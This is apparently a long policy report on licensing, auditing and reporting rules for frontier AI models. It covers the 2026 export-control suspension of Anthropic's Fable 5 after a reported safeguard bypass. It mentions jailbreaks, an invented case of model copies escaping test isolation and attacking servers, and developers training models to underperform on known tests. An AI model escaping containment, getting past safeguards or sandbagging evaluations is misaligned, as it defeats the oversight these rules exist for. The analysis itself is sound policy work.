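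Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would do all the testing at first, because there is no healthy market in independent verification organisations, which are private bodies authorised by the government to check developers. If a market develops, each developer would face one examination by the government and one by a verifier it chose itself. Later there might be two verifiers, with the government assigning the second. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, so that verifiers are not paid directly by the developers they check. The regulator would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer.

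Verifiers could check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, but only the government could decide whether the plan is good enough. This division of labour would guard against some of what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. A large disagreement between two examinations would lead to a review, which would help catch problems that one examiner missed, but not those that both missed.

A model that fails a requirement may still be approved. Under *Certified Safe*, the board can ask for more evidence, or the company can change the model and repeat many of the tests, or narrow the intended use. If the successor can't reliably refuse attackers, for example, the company might sell it only to vetted security teams rather than to the public. The final approval lists the permitted uses and makes every other use illegal. It can also require the company to monitor the model and have a procedure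 for shutting it down.

Under ARI's blueprint, each developer publishes a safety framework instead of waiting for approval. The framework covers five areas: weapons capable of mass harm, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and the use of AI to automate AI research. It must state which test results would trigger safeguards and when development or deployment has to stop. If examiners and the developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the work should halt until they resolve the disagreement.

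An examiner's objection can stop the successor model under either design. If the examiners are slow, the company has to wait under *Certified Safe*, so an understaffed agency would hold up useful models. ARI's blueprint lets the company go ahead in that situation, which means the agency would miss dangerous models instead.

### Reporting, suspension and appeal

Developers would have continuing duties after approval. *Certified Safe* proposes that they report harmful incidents and near misses to a central database and that the agency inspect their premises. ARI also requires prompt reports of safety incidents and protects employees who disclose violations.

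ARI would also require developers to report how far they have automated their own research, since models that improve other models could outpace the rules. Developers would report every quarter and within four business days of an important change, a timetable the blueprint borrows from the rules for publicly listed companies. The reports would include the share of computing devoted to autonomous work and the share of its results that a person checks. For example, if the flaw-finder's successor began writing most of the code for the next model, the government would learn of it before that model was built.

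Such reports are worth little if developers are punished for honesty. Under the American policy on dangerous biology, a researcher who fails to recognise and report a dangerous result can lose five years of funding. ARI promises not to penalise developers for a truthful disclosure alone and protects those who correct their own mistakes in good faith, but it punishes statements that a developer knows to be false. Developers who pass an examination can still be sued, so liability would continue to help control risks, as Shavell recommends.

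If an inspection reveals problems, the agency in *Certified Safe* could fine the company or suspend or revoke its approval, and would only have to find that the company had broken a condition. The emergency power in ARI's blueprint is narrower. A senior official could halt development, internal use or release immediately, or recall a model from service, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to win, and the losing side could appeal.

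The government only has to file its request within seventy-two hours. That is still a short time to gather evidence about a new danger, but a power to close down a company's main product for months without a judge would be easy to abuse. The ordinary licence also has a gap, since the law has to say what a company may do while it appeals. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when, because the constitutional right to fair procedure depends on it. A company halfway through a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars would want to know whether it has a right to finish.

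### Developer, training run or release?

Smith describes several ways to arrange the licences. An authority could grant a single licence before development starts and attach conditions to every later stage. It could require separate licences for the data centre, the training run and the release. Or it could require a licence only for the release, and refuse it unless the company had trained the model safely.

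| Licence for | What the authority examines | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Security, staff and safety practices | A careless company starting at all | A dangerous model from a careful company |
| The training run | Plans, forecasts and the data centre | Theft during training, and tests without proper isolation | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| The release | The finished model | Sale or publication of a dangerous model | Theft, internal use and accidents before release |

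The release licence imposes the least burden, because the authority examines an existing model and does not restrict research. Requiring safe training as a condition of the licence gives a company some reason to be careful before release. That reason disappears if the company does not plan to release the model.

Harm can also happen while the company is still testing. In another invented example, the company tests how well the successor can attack computer networks by running many copies of it in an environment that its engineers believe is isolated. A flaw in the isolation lets some of the copies get out and break into another company's servers. No customer has used the model yet, and the company hasn't applied to release it.

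A check at release would come too late to prevent an accident during a test, and it might make one more likely, since a release licence could require developers to run this kind of test. Rules for the test itself could help, by covering how the developer isolates the copies, who watches them, and what happens if one gets out. An authority could attach those rules to a training licence or a developer's licence. ARI's standards would also apply to such a test, because they cover models regardless of who uses them or where. The blueprint justifies this scope with evidence that models can become dangerously capable inside a company before the public has access to them.

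Having such a rule on paper wouldn't be enough, though. The company believes that the copies are isolated and would say so in its application, and only an inspector who tried to break the isolation would learn otherwise. Incident reporting could also be slow, because the company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, and the victim might discover it first without knowing who was behind it.

*Certified Safe* suggests that a government might begin by requiring approval before release, then add approval before training once models become more tempting to steal. The risk of an accident like this one is a good reason to regulate internal testing sooner than that. It is a weaker reason to require approval before every large training run, because a binding isolation rule with inspections could address the same danger without delaying the run.

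### Can anyone write the criteria?

Licensing depends on someone being able to define the standards a model must meet, and Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can. In a passage quoted in *Certified Safe*, they point to "the need to develop, often *ex ante*, criteria for granting and revoking" licences. They also argue that proposed AI rules often don't match the harm that prompted them, and that making a rule more concrete exposes more conflicts between the things people want from it.

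The flaw-finder illustrates both complaints. A government might license it to protect hospitals from ransomware when the hospitals' main problem is old software that nobody has repaired. Funding repairs could then do more good than a licence. Any rule about who may use the successor would also require the authority to decide who should bear the inconvenience. Strict vetting would keep out many criminals, but also a small hospital whose one-person security team has no time for the paperwork.

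*Certified Safe* largely agrees that the criteria are a problem, and doubts that its scheme can succeed without much more work on them. One difficulty is that testing for dangers one at a time may not show that a system is safe. The successor might refuse every request to attack a hospital and still help with ten innocent-looking requests that together amount to an attack. Aviation regulators add special conditions to the standard rules for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. An AI agency could do the same, starting with broad principles and adding specific tests as it learned. But a principle such as "low risk of misuse" leaves a great deal to the judgment of the official who applies it.

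ARI partly avoids the problem by basing its standards on what developers already do. The regulator would study developers' published commitments, government analysis and independent research, and could raise the minimum when one developer showed that a higher standard was feasible. This makes the criteria much easier to write, but it also ties them to dangers that developers already know how to test for. ARI chose its five areas with developers' current testing abilities in mind. The regulator could add other areas, but probably only after someone had noticed them.

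The objection by Guha and colleagues is strongest against a licence meant to certify a finished model as safe, and weaker against conditions on security, isolation and reporting. An inspector doesn't need to settle what safety means for a language model to check whether a company encrypts its model weights or limits who can copy them. A government that took the objection seriously could still license developers, as long as it didn't present the licence as proof that a model is safe.

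### What the US Constitution allows

In the United States, requiring a licence to release a model might count as requiring a licence to speak. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein sued the government because arms-export rules required him to get a licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal court held that his code was protected speech. On appeal, according to Mark and Scher, the judges declined to protect object code, which instructs a machine and isn't meant for human readers. The case never reached the Supreme Court, which has not decided whether software is speech.

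Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers read, teach and discuss them, but not the weights, which are trillions of numbers that nobody can discuss one by one. A critic could answer that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so its weights can't be separated from the expression. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect the text a person generates with a model as that person's speech.

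If releasing a model counts as speech, a licence is a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts accept such licensing only if the law sets clear standards, the authority decides promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal.

The last requirement is hard to reconcile with approval regulation, in which the developer has to prove that its product is safe. If a court insisted on it, the government would instead have to prove that the successor was dangerous. Mark and Scher note that the safeguards aren't necessary if a rule is content-neutral, meaning that it controls only the time, place and manner of speech and doesn't single out particular topics or views. Much therefore depends on whether a court considers the tests content-neutral.

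A test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon looks like a rule about the content of speech, so it would have to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher are hopeful because of *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not require it to prove that an attack was imminent. They think the case would support rules about biological weapons, but that some courts may find the risk of losing control over AI too speculative.

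The successor to the flaw-finding system might be easier to regulate. Courts have upheld limits on software based on what it does, and have allowed a prosecution for exporting a program that simulates nuclear reactors. A working attack on a hospital's network does the same damage whatever its code expresses. If a court viewed a licensing rule as a limit on what the software does, it would apply only intermediate scrutiny, which requires the rule to be substantially related to an important government interest.

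A licence condition that banned a company from publishing its research would face a much stricter test. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979, a court accepted such an argument and blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

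Restrictions on releasing AI models would need authorisation from Congress, even if they respected free speech. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could restrict the release of AI models in general. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his reporting rules, exists to secure supplies for national defence, and they consider it too risky a basis for keeping models off the market. Congress would have to explicitly authorise an agency to stop releases and give it a principle to follow.

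The agency would then have to write its rules. The White House can spend up to 90 days reviewing a draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House may take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days, or 360 if a complicated rule needs 180 days of comments, not counting the time to draft the rule and respond to the public. At Ball's rate of decline, the cost of matching the successor could fall almost tenfold while the agency was changing its threshold. Congress can exempt an agency from the White House review, and Mark and Scher think it should. Congress can also waive the public comments, but the agency would then lose an early warning from the developers and researchers most likely to spot a bad rule. Courts could still strike down a rule that the agency couldn't support with evidence.

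## What happened when the United States required a licence for AI models?

Congress has never passed a law requiring a licence to release an AI model. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export law, which was not designed for this purpose, to require a licence for two models made by Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day, and the government withdrew the requirement 18 days later. This is the closest the United States has come to trying AI licensing.

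### How export licensing works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which civilian and dual-use exports need a licence, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to make or use an item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and what the recipient plans to do with it. For example, a chip design might need a licence for export to China but not to Canada.

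An export rule can apply to a company's own staff, even when nothing crosses a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats that as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export.

Most licence requirements are in published rules, but the bureau can also use an is-informed letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a specific item or transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department doesn't publish the letters, but it often follows them with a public rule.

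Software has been hard to control under this system before. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, which is why Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish Snuffle. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread abroad and, as with published model weights, no order could have recalled them. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before giving up. American companies sold deliberately weakened encryption products to foreigners, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break a message encrypted with one of them. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

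In January 2025 the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule created the first American export control on AI models. According to Timewell, a Japanese company, it covered the weights of frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁶ operations. The control applied to sending the weights abroad, but not to letting foreigners use a model that stayed on American servers. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it thought would stifle innovation, and chose not to enforce it in the meantime.

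### An order that disclaimed licensing

The administration became more interested in checking models after Anthropic announced in April 2026 what its Mythos model could do. An early draft of an executive order would have made review before release mandatory, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May the draft made review voluntary and allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but refused a few hours before. The lobbying firm BGR says that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns.

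On 2 June Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, which cut the 90 days to 30. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use these tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. The 30 days would therefore not necessarily fall just before the public launch.

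Under one clause, this part of the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public version, Fable 5, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. It went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

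Amazon's researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed their findings to the Treasury Secretary and that a 24-hour scramble followed. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials phoned the company and, without giving details, asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

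At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick hadn't restricted access for Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers.

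| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small group of approved partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks about admitting others |

A licence that depends on who the user is will do more damage than intended if the developer can't tell users apart. Here, the people who lost access included the defenders Anthropic had made Mythos 5 for. Anthropic could have collected proof of nationality in advance, but it had no notice that it would need to.

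On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the requirement for Mythos 5 only, exempting certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

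Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was in much the same position as a licence holder because it had to meet conditions and could lose its permission. It also made broader commitments of its own in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), including giving government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Administration officials gave their reasons mostly through anonymous briefings. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A senior official complained that Anthropic had not taken the government's request for fixes seriously. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.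 People close to the company denied most of this, saying it had replied to the White House within 15 minutes and had never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic describes the bypass very differently. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight of the other models tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If these results are right, restricting access to Fable 5 did not keep this particular ability from foreigners, because they already had it through other models.

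Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but the government has published no evidence against them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When members of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that researchers from the center tested the safeguards Fable 5 had before the shutdown and those it had afterwards, and agreed that they were extremely strong.

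A better argument for the government is that the bypass may have been a sign of a more serious one to come. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. Anthropic also expects somebody to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of attacks. Somebody who thought the Amazon report made such a jailbreak much more likely could reasonably want a pause, even if the report itself was harmless.

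A small bypass is weak evidence of a large one. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic says the US government took part in that work in the weeks before the launch. So officials had some chance to object to releasing a powerful model with imperfect safeguards. Anthropic argues that every model on the market has similar narrow weaknesses, and that recalling models over them would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

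The two sides had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily people could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero for added ability. A government shouldn't simply adopt a scale written by the companies it oversees, but with a published scale the two sides would at least have seen what they disagreed about.

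The shutdown led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, even though the technique, by Anthropic's own account, posed little threat.

### Did export law allow it?

Just Security wrote its analysis before outsiders knew the legal grounds, and discussed the power to send letters about activities that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, and the grounds turned out to be different. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two:

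- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users or uses in countries such as China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown considers the use of both provisions novel. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use an item, but Lutnick didn't identify any item for which someone would need Fable 5. The military intelligence provision also applies to particular countries, while his requirement covered all foreigners, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That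 concern would support a licence requirement for users in China or Russia much better than a worldwide one.

The hardest question is whether a person who uses a model receives an export. When a customer in Toronto sends a request to a model running in the United States, the customer receives an answer but never sees the weights, which stay in the country. Companies read three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, to mean that using software remotely isn't an export. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the first concluded that a cloud provider isn't the exporter of technology that a customer creates on the provider's computers. A pending bill would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters doubt the department has that power now.

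The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for the government. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. If officials think a foreigner might be able to unlock it, the cautious response is to stop access first and settle the technical arguments later. A narrower argument avoids some of the trouble with remote access. If Fable 5 writes a working attack for someone in another country, the attack crosses the border even if the weights do not. Mayer Brown thinks Commerce may have been targeting dangerous output of this sort rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. That argument would fit a rule about hacking tools better than a ban that also covers harmless requests, such as asking for a recipe.

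The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the government's actions a stark contradiction of the executive order's clause on licensing. As a matter of policy it is hard to disagree, since the two came ten days apart. Legally, the clause means only that the order itself doesn't authorise licensing, and it doesn't forbid officials from using another law. But they did need one, as Just Security argued in an article on the order, because the administration could not have created a mandatory system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Whether export law was that statute remains unsettled, because the only lawsuit over the letter ended before a judge could decide.

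### Who could object?

When a company applies for an export licence, officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. Kessler confirmed to Congress that Lutnick's letter had no such interagency review and said none was required. An application to sell one controlled machine to one foreign buyer may therefore get a wider review than the decision to cut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

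The lack of review made the letter fast, which is valuable if a model is helping attackers. Writing an ordinary regulation could have taken most of a year. But although access stopped within hours, restoring it took 18 days, during which nobody outside the negotiations could test the government's evidence.

Anthropic had few ways to challenge the decision and chose to negotiate. A company can normally ask the under secretary who runs the export bureau to reconsider a decision, but his superior had signed this one. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the law that people usually use to challenge a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but courts tend to be cautious about overruling officials on national security.

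One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue the US government. The California company, which makes software for lawyers, had developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion filed its case on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asking the court to set the directive aside. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the claims two weeks later, after access was restored.

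The government could therefore use the same legal theory again without a court having examined it. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would have prevented this by limiting emergency orders to 72 hours. Officials would have had to go to court by 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June. The models might still have stayed offline for 18 days, but a judge would have seen the evidence.

### One company ordered, another asked

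On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to release them more widely, but the government had asked it not to. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI also said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

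OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models, which the Center for American Progress treats as an implicit threat to every developer. Kessler came close to agreeing when a congressman asked him how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The United States had a voluntary review backed by the possibility of a compulsory licence, so a careful company would treat the review as nearly compulsory.

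It is harder to say whether the government treated the two companies fairly. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, and OpenAI received no letter about it. The difference may simply reflect timing, since officials could ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its release, while Fable 5 was already public. Or it may reflect hostility toward Anthropic. In February and March the administration had designated the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

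On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down that designation and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she called the record behind the government's actions "slim". Her ruling makes it reasonable to suspect that the export letter was retaliation, but doesn't settle the question, because a different department sent the letter under different laws. Officials have no good way to dispel that suspicion, since the letter was secret and went to a single company. Rasser argues that the process would have been wrong even if the technical case was sound. Without a trusted body to check the claims, he says, the government ends up taking one technology company's word over another's.

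Using export law also puts closed models at an unfair disadvantage to open ones, which is backwards from a safety point of view. The export regulations generally exempt software and technology that anyone can freely download. A developer that publishes its weights may therefore need no licence, while one that keeps its weights private, watches for abuse and can shut the model down may need one for every foreign customer.

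Critics came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation, saying officials had dismissed the risks, hired no experts, and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system", according to Politico remarks quoted by PYMNTS. Some European lawmakers were more worried about depending on products that Washington could switch off than about procedure.

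The voluntary framework might have addressed some of these complaints. The administration finished it around the 1 August deadline and invited companies to a meeting, but a White House official wouldn't describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had read it and that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

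The government has a good reason to classify the tests. If a developer knew the exact questions in a hacking test, it could train its model to do badly on them, and a hostile state could learn what American officials fear most. But these risks don't explain why a company can't know how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how to contest it.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question has practical importance for Anthropic, because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its release.

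## Which rules on approval, audit and reporting exist or are proposed?

Howard Lutnick's letter cut off two AI models within hours. Few published rules on advanced AI give an official that much power. Most American rules require developers to describe their precautions, and some also require an outside auditor. China requires developers to get permission before they offer a chatbot to the public. The table lists the main rules, roughly in order of how much power they give the reviewer.

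| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who it covers | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September | Six companies | An auditor the company hires | The company |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | In force; in force from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | State officials, who receive reports | No official |
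| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Developers of the largest models | Outside auditors | No official |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Developers of models sold in the EU | European Commission | The Commission, usually after release |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Delayed to 2027 and 2028 | Makers of systems for hiring, credit and similar uses | Mostly the maker | National authorities |
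| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Developers of the largest models | Auditors and independent verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced in the Senate | Developers of the largest models | Energy Department | The law itself, if a developer won't cooperate |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Draft, unpublished in September | Developers of the most capable models | Undecided | The government, subject to a court challenge |
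| China's generative AI rules | In force | Services offered to the Chinese public | Internet regulator | The regulator, before release |

### Publishing a safety plan

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months. They must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate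 danger.

The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer breaks the promises in its own framework. But officials can't demand a better framework, so a company that promises little has few commitments it could be penalized for breaking. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works in much the same way and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours.

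*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, examined nine sets of rules and commitments. All nine share four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. The stricter American bills failed, while those that became law mostly required what the leading companies already did. For example, in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills has that requirement.

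One of the nine documents came from a developer, Anthropic, which wrote its Frontier Model Transparency Framework as a blueprint for legislators who were debating the state bills. The framework would apply only to the largest developers and rely on disclosure. CSIS was surprised that it leaves out measures to protect a model's weights, which nearly all the other documents include.

A law based on existing practice costs companies little, and it stops them from quietly dropping a precaution when a competitor gets ahead. But like ARI's standards, it offers less protection against unfamiliar dangers.

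### Adding an auditor

Legislators have found it harder to agree on outside audits. New York's lawmakers required them in the first version of the RAISE Act but dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California's lawmakers added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, so a developer there only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, and CSIS counts it as a firm obligation.

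On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency.

A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes such an organisation as an auditor that a state agency has designated for its expertise. The auditor could check a model against either state law or an "advanced safety standard". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyses that bill as it stood a year before it passed, describes the register as a way to set minimum standards for audits that other state laws call for.

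California will have approved auditors, but SB 53 still doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. This order may be sensible, since requiring audits before there are competent auditors would lead to bad audits. Keeping audits voluntary could also leave the auditors with few customers. A developer with good practices might pay for an audit to impress clients or insurers, but a careless one could decline.

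### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an external auditor will check it again, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the whole process.

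The accord originally had no timetable for these steps. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies and the White House agreed on some dates on 3 December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

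An auditor hired on the first date could therefore wait a month for the standards it is supposed to check. The standards may also differ between companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out best practices.

The auditor reports to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. This could work well because directors, unlike an auditor, can dismiss an executive who ignores them. But the directors also answer to shareholders, and a company that ignored its auditor wouldn't break any law. The accord calls for more oversight inside the company than Illinois's law does, but it gives outsiders no way to enforce it.

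### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator much more power over a frontier model, though mostly after release. A developer whose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can also apply these rules to a smaller model that it considers just as risky.

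These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

The developer doesn't need approval before releasing the model, and CSIS notes that the Act itself doesn't require outside evaluations. A code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, does call for them in most cases. A developer can skip them if it can't find qualified evaluators, or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The Act also covers more kinds of harm than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

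A separate part of the Act regulates systems according to their use. The program that screens job applicants is classed as high-risk, for example, but the flaw-finder generally isn't. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security.

For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the maker carries out the assessment itself rather than seeking outside approval. Outside bodies check some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already needed an outside check. A company that assesses its own hiring program has to write down its evidence, which helps anyone who investigates later, but the program may start rejecting applicants before anyone independent reads that evidence.

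The EU planned to apply most of these high-risk rules from August 2026. In July it postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

### The FRONTIER Act

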